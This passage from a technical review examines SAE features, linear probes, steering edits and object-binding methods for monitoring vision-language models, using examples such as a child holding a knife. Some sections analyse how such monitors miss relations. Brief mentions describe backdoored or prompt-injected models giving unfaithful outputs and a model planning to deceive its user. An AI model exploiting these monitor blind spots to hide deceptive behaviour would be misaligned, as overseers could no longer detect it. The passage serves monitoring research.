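Rogers and colleagues gave the SAE an average over all image tokens instead of one patch at a time, which discards binding information early. They also tested on ordinary attempts, not on swap pairs. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps more location information by examining features separately for each region of the scene. However, it takes each feature's maximum over the whole attempt, which discards information about when the feature was active.

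Some content is unsafe only in combination, as when a picture and a text that are harmless separately are toxic together. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in LlavaGuard, a model built to judge image safety, and in Qwen3.5. They pooled each model's hidden states at layer 24 into one vector and trained an SAE on these vectors. But their main detection scores come from classifiers on the pooled vectors, so the scores describe the SAE's input, not its features.

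The classifiers sorted examples into harmless, openly toxic and toxic only in combination. For Qwen3.5, accuracy was 88.2% on groups of examples held out from training, but the classifier relied mostly on the text rather than on its combination with the picture. When Park and colleagues removed the picture, the average probability it gave to "toxic in combination" was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for picture and text together. For LlavaGuard, accuracy fell from 91.3% on a random split to 33.4% on held-out groups, about what guessing among three equally common classes would give.

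Park and colleagues also subtracted the text-only and picture-only vectors from the vector for both together. If the model just added its two inputs, this would leave nothing that depends on either. A classifier on the remainder reached 98.4% on held-out groups for LlavaGuard and 64.2% for Qwen3.5. But if pooling means averaging over tokens, the remainder can still contain traces of the text or the picture alone, so even 98.4% doesn't prove that LlavaGuard represents the combination. A swap pair would be a stricter control than removing an input. Both scenes would contain the same two pictures and two texts, but only one way of matching them would be harmful.

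### Sparse features against linear probes

A monitor doesn't need an SAE at all. A designer can train a linear probe on the model's raw activations, and whether SAE features work better is a long-running dispute. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write the two scores as

$$\text{linear probe: } \theta^\top \mathrm{Agg}(A), \qquad \text{SAE probe: } \theta^\top \mathrm{Agg}(Z_k).$$

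$A$ contains the raw activations of all tokens, and Agg combines them into one vector, for example by taking the mean or maximum. $Z_k$ contains the activations of the $k$ SAE features whose mean activation differs most between positive and negative training examples. Each probe has its own learned weights $\theta$.

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) summarises the two best-known results, both from 2025 and both unfavourable to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from SAE probes, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in data unlike the training set. Other teams had better results, including one at the Japanese company Rakuten that used SAE probes to find personal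 data in production.

Mallagundla and Patel's own monitor labels each token of a language model's response with one of seven business topics. On the larger of two Gemma 3 models, one type of classifier scored 96.4% with selected SAE features and 96.3% with raw activations. Another type scored 95.5% with SAE features and 97.5% with raw activations. They conclude that SAEs aren't necessary for accuracy but keep the monitor small, at 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for raw activations. Computing the selected features takes another 3.8 million encoder weights, which brings the SAE versions to between 5.2 and 7.4 million and narrows the gap.

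Results for other kinds of input are mixed too. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on DINOv2's summary token to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 83.8% with SAE codes and 83.2% with the original vectors. SAE codes also did better on deliberately difficult photographs (61.8% against 58.2%), but they did worse on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the classes (66.3% against 75.2%). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) found that SAE features from a speech recognition model matched or beat raw activations on several datasets, and that 50 to 100 features were enough.

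An SAE therefore seems to add little accuracy in detecting a known concept. Its main advantage is that someone can inspect the named features behind a flag, which depends on the names being right.

Swap pairs might be an exception. A linear probe on the average of $N$ patch vectors computes

$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p x_p\Big)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p w^\top x_p,$$

so it only ever adds up one score per patch, and it can't separate a swap pair if each object's vector is the sum of its attributes. A conjunctive feature such as "red square" can, provided that the SAE encodes each patch before the averaging. This advantage exists only if the dictionary has learned that feature, and none of the comparisons above tested for it.

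A designer who has examples of the dangerous relation could also train a linear probe on it directly, but such examples are usually rare. In tests on spam detection in text, Tyagi and Heimersheim found that with one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives worked better than training on an equal number. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless emails, the extra negatives raised the share of spam caught by an average of 9 percentage points across the five best probes.

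For the knife monitor, the most useful negatives would be the 380 images of a child near a knife that is on a table or in someone else's hand. A probe trained with only ordinary photographs as negatives could succeed by learning that a child and a knife are both present. In the invented example, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 100 false alarms for 20 real cases, a precision of 17% at best.

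### When presence is enough

Many monitors don't need to detect which attribute goes with which object. If a toy shop bans pictures of knives from its website, a knife is a violation whoever is holding it. A check for hallucinated objects or off-topic text also only needs to detect whether something is present.

The presence of two objects can also be a good proxy for a relation between them. In the invented example, the whole-image rule has 5% precision because the child holds the knife in only 20 of the 400 images that contain both. If the child held the knife in 360 of those images, the same rule with the same features would have 90% precision. A designer can estimate this share from a sample of flagged images before deciding whether binding matters.

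Even a rule with 5% precision can work as a first filter. It reduces the 10,000 images to 400, which a slower and more accurate system can then examine. If the second check takes 100 times as much compute per image as the first, the filter cuts total compute by 95%. Mallagundla and Patel mention a deployed-style example from text, Constitutional Classifiers++, which runs a probe that takes little compute before a larger classifier. With the same features and thresholds, the whole-image rule is the safest first stage. Two features that are active together on a patch or an object are also active somewhere in the image, so this rule catches every case that the narrower rules would catch.

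The filter's features still need high sensitivity, because the second stage never receives an image that the first one clears. If each feature misses one object in ten, the filter misses about four of the 20 real cases. The defence also works only if there is a second stage. On a building site, an alarm that went straight to the site manager would sound for much of the day, because workers and excavators are so often in view together.

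### Tests on matched pairs

Nobody seems to have published a test of an SAE monitor on swap pairs. Zhou's study of building sites comes closest. It used 355 pairs of edited photographs as well as ordinary ones. To make each pair, Zhou removed all the workers from a photograph and pasted one of them back in, close to the excavator in one version and farther away in the other. Both versions contain the same worker and the same excavator, so a rule based on presence alone should produce the same result for both.

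Qwen2.5-VL behaved much like such a rule. It answered "hazard" for 11% of the scenes without a worker, 76% of those with a distant worker and 85% of those with a nearby one. A second model, InternVL3.5, answered "hazard" for all 710 pictures.

Zhou then trained SAEs at several points in Qwen2.5-VL and looked for the best single feature for each property. The best "worker" feature had an AUC of 0.857 and the best "excavator" feature 0.826. The best feature for whether the worker was close to the excavator reached only 0.548, barely above chance. Yet a linear probe on the model's averaged activations at the same layer scored 0.824, so the activations did contain that information. A monitor that checks named features one at a time would have detected the worker and the excavator but missed that they were close together.

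Zhou concludes that the model spreads the relation over many features. The SAE may also have lost part of the relation, since its reconstructions left out 16% to 21% of the variation. A classifier trained on all the features together could help distinguish these explanations. The linear probe's AUC fell to 0.521 on the 140 unedited photographs, so the probe may have learned something specific to a single pasted worker on level ground.

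These pairs also differ from the knife and the toy because only the worker moves. A feature for the worker's position in the picture could therefore separate some pairs without relating the worker to the excavator. In a swap pair, the same positions are filled in both pictures, and only the combination changes.

Results depend on the scoring method as well as the pictures. A whole-image rule that flags everything would score 50% on individual pictures and zero on pairs. Qwen2.5-VL judged 55% of Zhou's edited pictures correctly, but it got both pictures right in only 47 of the 355 pairs (13%). *BindCLIP* (2026), which matches images to captions, raised the number of pairs with both arrangements correct from 4 to 17 out of 410, but this improvement did not appear in accuracy on individual items.

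## What steering a feature does in a scene with several objects

A monitor only reads a dictionary feature, while steering uses it to change what the model does. A designer might turn down "knife" so that knives no longer affect the model's output, or turn up "red" so that the model represents a car as red. The feature's direction determines which attribute changes, but not which object is affected.

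### The edit and its reach

Let $x_p$ be the vector of token $p$ at some layer, $w$ the feature's direction with length 1, and $a_p$ the feature's activation on that token. Most steering edits have the form

$$x_p' = x_p + m_p\,\delta_p\,w.$$

The mask $m_p$ is 1 for the tokens the experimenter edits and 0 for the others. The number $\delta_p$ is the strength of the edit.

Suppose a photograph shows two identical blue cars, and the left one should turn red. These are the results of turning up "red" on every patch with the three usual methods:

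| Method | Size of the push $\delta_p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | $\alpha$ | Both cars and the road get the same push towards red |
| Set a fixed value | $\alpha - a_p$ | "Red" ends up equally active on every patch |
| Multiply | $(\gamma-1)\,a_p$ | Nothing changes, because "red" is inactive on both cars |

To see why none of these picks out the left car, compare a patch $L$ on the left car with the matching patch $R$ on the right one:

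$$w^\top x_L' - w^\top x_R' = w^\top(x_L - x_R) + m_L\delta_L - m_R\delta_R.$$

If steering changes both patches by the same amount, the last two terms cancel, and the left car is no redder relative to the right one than before. Later layers may still respond more strongly for one car, perhaps because the other is in shadow, but the experimenter doesn't control which. The edit needs a mask that treats the cars differently, such as an outline of the left car, and the "red" feature can't provide one. Assouel and colleagues' swap of attention keys also specified locations, changing only the patches at two chosen positions. Even with a perfect mask, attention in later layers can carry the change to the other car's tokens.

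The summary token offers no patches to choose from. If it were a plain sum of attributes, a scene with only the left car red would have the same vector as one with only the right car red, so no edit could produce one and not the other. An address could exist if the model had echo features, with one "red" for each place. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers a single image vector by amplifying all the features active in its code $c$:

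$$v = D(\gamma c) - D(c),$$

where $D$ is the SAE's decoder and $v$ is the vector to add. This strengthens the cars, their colours and the road together.

An attempt to turn the left car red can end in four ways:

| Left car | Right car | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Success |
| Red | Red | The edit worked but spilled over |
| Blue | Red | The edit changed the wrong car |
| Blue | Blue | The edit failed on the right car and did no other damage |

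A test that only asks whether the model now sees a red car would count the first three as successes.

### Steering CLIP's label for the whole image

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of whole-image effect. They set one feature to a high value on all patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their score is about $1/n$ for a feature that moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to ten words or fewer. Of 12,000 features sampled from one late layer, 1,322 passed, and about 100, including a "dragon" feature, moved all the probability to a single word. The probabilities describe the whole picture, so a "red" feature that turned both cars red could get a perfect score.

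They also removed misleading cues by setting features to zero. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, blond hair misleads CLIP when it classifies gender. Switching off the "blond" features raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%. In Waterbirds, where each picture has one bird pasted onto a background, switching off background features raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 22.4% to 24.6%. Both gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a group of 180 portraits, which would mean the edit corrected about six.

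The test on misleading text is closer to a scene with two objects. Each picture showed an object with the wrong word written over it, and CLIP tends to name the word. Switching off 495 text-related features raised accuracy on three test sets, from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. The edit could be selective because text and objects activate different features. If a picture contained both a shop sign and a misleading label, the edit would probably suppress both words.

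*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used a picture of a church and a golf ball, which a small image classifier labelled "church". Weakening the classifier's weights along a "church" feature changed the label to "golf ball", and so did strengthening them along a "golf ball" feature. But the classifier gives only one label per picture, so the switch doesn't show whether its representation of the other object stayed intact. The method changes the weights permanently, so it also applies to every later picture. Suppressing a "tower" feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, hardly affected churches and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Those side effects were on other classes in other pictures, not on a second object in the same scene.

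### Steering a model that describes pictures

A model that writes descriptions can report on each object separately. Pach and colleagues set one feature to a chosen value on all of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, then decoded the edited codes and passed the results to the language model. To test suppression, they set each of 100 features to a negative value and asked the model to describe pictures. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the concept had disappeared and whether the model still described unrelated content correctly.

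The published percentages can be rearranged to separate the two kinds of failure:

| | Unrelated content kept | Unrelated content lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept removed | 52.5% | 11.9% |
| Concept still there | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The edit failed to remove its target in 35.6% of cases and damaged something else in 18.6%. For comparison, the researchers steered with the difference between average activations, which removed the concept about as often but lost unrelated content in 61.3% of cases. The SAE directions are clearly more selective between concepts. But the test for damage used unrelated images, so it doesn't measure the effect on a second object beside the target.

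Two examples do show several objects. One is a cutting board with knives and strawberries. As the researchers lowered the "knife" feature, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the board and the strawberries. In the other, a laptop disappeared from the description but a holder full of pencils stayed. Editing every patch can work here because each feature belongs to one kind of object. It doesn't work for changing just one of two objects of the same kind. If an adult and a child each held a knife, lowering "knife" on every patch would tend to hide both.

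This method also replaces every token with the SAE's reconstruction, so any detail that the reconstruction loses is missing from the whole scene, even where the feature was inactive.

### Editing only the active patches

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid that loss and also limit the reach of the edit. Their method, RecSAEI, keeps the original patch vectors and adds only the change due to one feature:

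$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k.$$

Here $h_p$ is the patch's vector, $z_{p,k}$ the activation of feature $k$ and $w_k$ its direction. The method ranks the patches by activation and edits the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the total activation, with a minimum of four patches. This is meant to protect regions that contribute little to the feature. The edited vectors pass through the encoder's last layer, and a separate decoder turns them into an image, so people can see what changed. For one bird feature, the pictures that activated it most could have suggested tail colour, tail pose or flight, but the edited images showed the tail getting whiter.

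To check the edits, Gu and colleagues fed the decoded images back into the encoder. The feature had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For features of the summary token, they steered a weighted mix of the patch features that most influenced the target, and the target moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases. Many edits therefore fail to move the target feature as intended, though the image decoder may be at fault rather than the feature.

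The 80% rule chooses patches without regard to which object they belong to. Suppose a scene has two equally red cars, each covering ten patches with equal activation. Reaching 80% of the total activation takes 16 patches, so at least six lie on each car. If the nearer car accounts for more than 80% of the activation, the edit may skip the farther one, regardless of which car the designer meant to edit. The rule also can't turn one of two blue cars red, because multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero.

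An "Elsewhere" feature was the most influential patch feature for several of the bird features that Gu and colleagues examined, and editing it alone altered almost the whole picture. It was active on the bird, but more strongly on the background, so choosing patches by how active the feature is on them would favour the bird's surroundings. In a scene with several objects, those surroundings could include the other objects.

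The pictures came from two bird collections, a car collection and ImageNet, and mostly show one main subject. Gu and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the change in the target feature with the average change in other features. But if an edit meant for one bird also brightened the tail of a second bird, both changes would appear in the target feature, so this measure wouldn't count the one to the second bird as a side effect.

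### Steering against hallucinated objects

Tests for hallucinated objects often use ordinary photographs showing several objects. In *SAVE*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models 10,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture, half of them about absent objects. They chose the feature with the largest difference in how often it was active between correct and wrong answers, then strengthened it while the model wrote captions. On 500 COCO photographs, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 31.2% to 21.4% for LLaVA-1.6, from 34.2% to 28.0% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 40.0% to 20.2% for Qwen2-VL.

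The feature seems to represent reliance on the picture in general rather than a particular object, so the edit doesn't need to target one. The measure also doesn't detect swapped attributes, and neither did the measures in Liang and colleagues' tests.

Part of the improvement may come from shorter captions. For Qwen2-VL, steering halved the share of captions with a hallucination, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell only from 7.2% to 5.9%, so the steered captions probably mentioned fewer objects. In an efficiency comparison in the supplement to *SAVE* (2026), steering cut LLaVA-NeXT's output from 215 tokens to 174.

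The supplement also has results on colour, count and position from the MME benchmark. Steering with the object-presence feature raised the colour score from 155 to 160 and left count and position unchanged. A feature chosen using a wider range of questions raised all three by 5 points. MME has only 60 questions per task, and one more correct answer can add 5 points, so these results are weak evidence for or against an effect. On another benchmark, LLaVA-1.6 improved on spatial questions (35.5 to 42.7) but got worse on knowledge (33.6 to 30.5) and on generating text (36.0 to 32.1). Steering too strongly made the model produce blanks or ask for more information about the image.

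In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report about 19% less object hallucination than the best earlier methods. They steer with a vector of visual information and intervene only at the depth where the model suppresses that information. Limiting the edit to a few layers does not limit it to a particular place in the image.

### Why a feature that predicts may not steer

A feature can be a good sign of a concept and still be a poor handle on it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy and suggest how it could arise. Suppose a layer of a language model adds a transformed copy of the previous token to each token:

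$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

In a speculative example from Wattenberg and Viégas, toxic content appears as the direction $v$ when the current word is toxic and as $Av$ when the previous word was. A probe trained only on harmless final words such as "the" learns $Av$. It may predict toxic text well, but subtracting $Av$ leaves $v$ in place, and $v$ may matter more for the next word. The best edit would subtract a mixture, $c_1 v + c_2 Av$, with weights found by experiment.

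Similarly, attention might copy a trace of "red" from the left car's patches to the right car's. A feature for that trace would predict that the picture contains a red car, but turning the feature down on the right car's patches would leave the left car red.

There is good evidence that vision features with clear names don't always steer well. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) scored 65,536 CLIP features on how clearly they matched a named concept and how well they steered LLaVA towards it. Each steering test gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to a fixed value on every token, and asked for one word. With each score split at its average, 18.8% of features were high on both, 19.9% were clear but steered poorly, and 25.0% steered well but were unclear. A clear name is therefore little help in choosing a feature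 to steer with, since about 49% of the clear features steered well, against 41% of the unclear ones. The wrong-object error couldn't occur in these tests because a white image has no objects.

Those results don't show that duplicate features cause the gap. Wattenberg and Viégas' explanation suggests that steering a combination of features should often work better than steering one, but the evidence is mixed. When Gu and colleagues spread a push of the same size over 256 patch features instead of 8, the target summary-token feature, measured after decoding and re-encoding, moved 12.6 units instead of 4.7. But in SAVE, strengthening the top three features gave hallucinations in 30.2% of captions, compared with 21.4% for the top feature alone. SAVE used the same strength setting in both cases, so the combined push from three features may have been too strong.

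Both studies also give direct examples of the gap between telling cases apart and changing the outcome by steering. Gu and colleagues computed the average difference between images where a feature was strongly active and images where it was weakly active, but steering along that difference barely changed the feature's activation. SAVE's best "hallucination" feature separated wrong answers from correct ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82. The hallucination rate was 31.2% without steering, rose to 38.0% when the feature was strengthened, and fell only to 29.8% when it was steered in the opposite direction.

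*Look Before You Steer* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on refusals in language models. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.3, a push of size 10 along one also moves the vector by 3 along the other. Features with many close neighbours therefore need a smaller push when those neighbours promote the same behaviour. Pushing "red" on a car might also bring in "orange" or "shiny". Masking the other car wouldn't prevent this side effect, because it would occur on the intended car.

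### Attributes that leak in image generators

Some image generators let an edit have an address in the prompt. Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, trained an SAE on the word vectors that guide such a generator. To find a direction for laughing, they compared the codes for pairs of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", and kept the features that increased most. They then added the direction to the code of just one word:

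$$e' = D\big(E(e) + \omega\,d\big),$$

where $e$ is the word's vector, $E$ and $D$ are the SAE's encoder and decoder, $d$ is the direction and $\omega$ its strength. Editing "woman" or "kid" selects who laughs in a picture of both. Another example changes one person's age while the other person and the background appear unchanged.

These are the clearest examples of an SAE edit reaching one object among several. But individual examples don't show how often an edit wrongly changes the other person, and neither do the paper's main measures, which score the whole image. The method also needs a separate word for each object. A prompt for "two cars" has only one word to edit, and even with "a red car and a blue car" the colours may not stay separate, because the text encoder mixes information between words.

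*Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with about 3,000 edits to 20 images. One score measures how closely the regions outside the target match the description of the edit, so lower is better. If only the left car should turn red, this score could detect a red tint on the right car or the road. The other score measures whether edits to several objects affect each other, as when one car should turn red and the other green but both turn brownish. With 20 images, the benchmark covers few arrangements of objects, but it measures the side effects that the SAE studies leave out.

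A similar test of a vision-language model could use three real pictures of the two cars, the first with both cars blue, the second with only the left car red, and the third with only the right car red. The experimenter would steer "red" in the first picture, once on every patch and once only inside an outline of the left car, and ask for the colour of each car. A successful edit should give the same answers as the second picture. If the answers match those for the third picture, the edit changed the wrong car, and if both cars stay blue, it failed to change the left car.

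## Monitors that read objects or pairs instead of single features

An experimenter who wants to turn only one of two cars red has to supply an outline of that car. A monitor also needs information beyond the features themselves, because they don't show which activations belong together. It could match each attribute to its object, read only the relevant part of the picture, or group the patches into objects before reading any features. Researchers have built designs for all three approaches, but apparently nobody has tested one on pictures like the knife and toy example.

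### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read statements such as "Alice lives in Laos" out of a language model's activations. They rely on binding IDs, the tags that link a name to its attribute. The method has three steps:

1. Simple classifiers examine each token. The country classifier has one direction per country and outputs the country whose direction best matches the activation, or nothing if every match falls below a threshold.
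2. A binding score measures how well the tags of two tokens agree.
3. For each country, occupation or food found in step 1, the method picks the name with the highest binding score and outputs the pair as a statement.

The second step is the hard one. Feng and colleagues start with a text about two people and move both people's tags to their midpoint, and likewise the tags of the two attributes. The model can then only guess who lives where. Next they look for a change $x$ to the names and a change $y$ to the attributes that together bring the right answers back. With $F(x,y)$ as the average probability of a right answer, they compute

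$$H = \nabla_x\nabla_y F(x,y) \approx U S V^\top, \qquad d(Z_s,Z_t) = Z_s^\top U_k S_k^2 U_k^\top Z_t.$$

The matrix $H$ has large entries for pairs of directions that restore the binding only when both change. $U_k$ contains the $k$ most important directions of $H$, and $S_k$ contains their strengths. The binding score of tokens $s$ and $t$ is $d$, which multiplies parts of two vectors, as the quadratic same-object probe does.

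Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions. They fitted the probes on template sentences about two people, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored the statements with the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements in both the output and the truth, divided by the number of distinct statements in either. Each text has six true statements, so swapping only the two countries leaves four shared statements out of eight and lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. The probes came within 10% of the score from prompting the model.

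When prompt injections, a planted backdoor or gender bias affected the model, the extracted statements were more faithful to the text than the model's own output. A monitor that relies on the model's answer about who has the knife would miss such cases.

Step 3 always chooses a name, so the method would assign an owner even to a knife lying on a table unless the designer added a minimum score. The method also infers the relation rather than reading it, getting "lives in" from the fact that Laos is a country. Identifying an object as a knife wouldn't show whether the child is holding it, looking at it or standing beside it.

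Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested relations using sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. Their motivating example is "the model plans to deceive the user" against "the user plans to deceive the model". They examined a proposed monitoring method that reads only the part of the activations it can translate into vocabulary words. In three language models, linear probes recovered the roles almost perfectly from the full activations, but did worse on the translatable part than on a random part of the same size. Monitors that list named concepts can therefore miss relations that the model represents, in text as well as in pictures.

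*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), also a text-only study, proposes another binding subspace for monitoring. The subspace's position shifts in a consistent pattern from one context to another, so a monitor fitted on one kind of text may need adjustment for the next.

There seems to be no published version for images. Building one would require classifiers that detect people and objects from the image tokens, and a binding matrix computed from questions such as "Who is holding the knife?" The main obstacle is that the tags in vision-language models seem to mostly encode position. The binding score might therefore measure closeness, and the monitor would assign the knife to whoever is nearest to it. That could be the wrong person when an adult holding the knife reaches across a child.

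### Foveated probes

A foveated probe concentrates on a small region of the picture, much as the eye does with its sharp central area, the fovea. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, applied one to the patch tokens of SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures as CLIP did. For patch tokens $x_i$, the probe computes

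$$s_i = \frac{\mathrm{LN}(x_i)^\top q}{T}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i.$$

Here $q$ is a learned query, LN puts the tokens on a common scale, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights $\alpha_i$ concentrate on a few patches. A small classifier turns $z$ into an answer. Training uses correct answers but no location labels. In the version for questions, a learned matrix converts the question's text vector into $q$, so different questions select different patches.

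The exponential lets a single query pick out a combination. Suppose the query adds 4 to a patch's score for the right colour and another 4 for the right shape. A patch with both gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a patch with only one.

The main test hid a small target among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which shared its colour or shape. The probe had to pick the target's combination, such as "red circle", from six options. The researchers also made swap pairs by copying pictures and exchanging the target's colour or shape with another object's, which left the overall counts of colours and shapes unchanged. A pair counted only if the probe got both pictures right. A second test used black shapes of many sizes and changed the target's shape in place. A third used photographs and asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the animal above and the animal below.

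| Readout | Coloured shapes | Black shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Foveated probe | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Given the target's true region | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| Guessing | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |

When the coloured target appeared alone, every readout was at least 99.6% accurate, so the averages fail because of the other objects. The target touches about nine of the 729 patches, so averaging shrinks any change to it by a factor of about 80, while the other objects add variation of their own. By the researchers' measure, changing the other objects affected the two global readouts 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did. For the foveated probe, the ratio was about 0.3. CLIP and a newer version of SigLIP showed the same pattern.

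The results on photographs are less encouraging. The foveated probe gets 17% of pairs right, which is about four times as good as the averages but still low. Some of the errors come from the benchmark, since many objects have several colours and the labels are noisy. The 33% reference score is also hard to interpret, because the main text describes it as an average over the target's existing tokens, but the appendix describes cropping the target and enlarging it to full size. An enlarged crop gives the image model a better view, so the gap between 17% and 33% may reflect information that the original tokens didn't contain.

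In the knife example, a foveated probe has a more basic limitation because it returns only one average. If its weights cover the adult, the child, the knife and the toy, the average may again lose the pairings. If they cover only the knife, the answer depends on whether the knife's tokens also describe the hand around it. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested attributes of single objects and leave more complex relations to future work.

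### Slot attention

Slot attention sorts the patches into groups without knowing what to look for. It keeps a fixed number $K$ of vectors, called slots, and makes them compete for the patches. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Draw $K$ starting slots at random from a learned distribution.
2. Compare every slot $s_k$ with every patch $x_n$, and divide each patch among the slots:

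$$A_{nk} = \frac{\exp\!\big(k(x_n)^\top q(s_k)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\!\big(k(x_n)^\top q(s_j)/\sqrt{d}\big)}.$$

3. Average the patches for each slot, weighted by its shares:

$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{\sum_n A_{nk}\,v(x_n)}{\sum_n A_{nk}}.$$

4. Update $s_k$ from $\hat{s}_k$ with a small recurrent network, then repeat from step 2, for three rounds in these experiments.

The functions $q$, $k$ and $v$ are learned linear maps, and $d$ is a scaling constant. The shares of each patch add up to 1, so a slot can take a larger share only if the other slots take less. The output is $K$ vectors, each with a map of its patches. In training, a decoder rebuilds the image or its patch features from the slots, which requires no labels.

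A monitor could keep its SAE and use these maps instead of pooling over the whole image. It would take each feature's maximum within a slot and flag the image if "child" and "knife" were both active in the same slot. This is the object rule from the monitoring example, and it works if each person has their own slot, which also covers whatever they hold.

Slots still fall far short of that on real photographs. The usual score matches each true object with the slot region that fits it best, then averages the overlap. DINOSAUR, a slot model built on DINO's features, scores 44.0% on the VOC photographs and 32.3% on COCO. A stronger model, SPOT, scores 48.3% and 35.0%. Two regions of equal size have an overlap of 35% when they share about half their area.

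Several slots may wrongly share one object, or one slot may hold several objects. In one of Chatzisavvas and colleagues' examples, a single slot covered two people and part of their boat. To keep slots from sharing an object, the researchers merge slots whose maps overlap, which raised DINOSAUR's score on VOC from 44.0% to 47.8%. After training with merging, the two people in the boat were also in separate slots.

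Merging can't catch every split, though. It measures the overlap of two maps $p$ and $q$ as

$$\frac{\sum_n p_n q_n}{\sum_n (p_n+q_n-p_nq_n)}.$$

If two slots each hold half of every patch of a dog, their overlap is $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. If one slot instead holds all of the dog's head and the other all of its body, the dog is just as fragmented, but the overlap is 0 and the slots are not merged. Wrongly merging two objects' slots is also a problem for a monitor, because the merged slot is a weighted average of their vectors and may no longer show which attributes belonged to which object.

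In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a model meant to find both objects and their parts. The first finds objects, then looks for parts inside each. The second finds parts and groups them into objects. On photographs with labelled parts, the first version located 2.2% of the parts and the second 1.7%, counting a part as located if a slot region overlapped it by at least half. When either version found both a part and its object, it assigned the part to the right object more than 96% of the time, but these cases made up under 1% of all parts, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

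When the same study gave a language model slots in place of ordinary patches, the best slots did worse than plain DINOv2 patches at captions (100.2 against 104.1 on the standard score) and slightly worse at answering questions (48.6% against 49.3%). Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out that rebuilding features doesn't determine what counts as an object. For example, a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs. The child and the knife should share a slot for the knife monitor, but a robot that has to take the knife away needs them in separate slots.

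A slot may outline an object correctly without encoding its attributes. In *Object-Aware DINO (Oh-A-Dino)*, Wagner and Harmeling (2025) searched image collections for pictures whose objects matched a query in shape, size, material and colour. With slots from a model called SlotDiffusion, retrieval got much worse when a second attribute had to match. DINO's features preserved shape and size but often lost colour and material. Retrieval compares vectors directly, so a trained probe might have recovered more attribute information from both the slots and DINO's features.

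### Following one object through a video

A foveated probe treats each frame separately, and so does basic slot attention. Its slots start from random draws, so the slot that holds the child in one frame may hold the adult in the next. Video models can instead start each slot from its state in the previous frame, which makes the slot resemble an object file.

In *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, Akan (2025) describes a model in which one part separates what an object is from its position and size, and a transformer then combines the slots across frames. Akan reports record results in segmenting objects in video without labels, and uses the slots to remove, replace or insert objects. This is the best evidence here that slots can follow an object. But a segmentation score also depends on the quality of the outlines, so it doesn't directly measure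 how often two objects swap slots. The hardest case is two children who look alike, because only their positions and movements can distinguish them when one walks behind the other.

A monitor that follows each person also has to update who holds the knife when the adult hands it over. Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to future work, and results from text models suggest that tracking them won't be easy. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to look for the current contents of a set of boxes after a series of operations. The final token of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, did not consistently encode the state of all the boxes. A monitor may therefore have to keep its own record of who holds what and update it at each handover.

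### Comparing the designs

| | Propositional probe | Foveated probe | Slot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Attribute values in simple texts | Right answers, no locations | None for grouping, some for naming |
| Main cost | Finding the binding matrix, once per model | Training a query and a small classifier | Training slots and a decoder |
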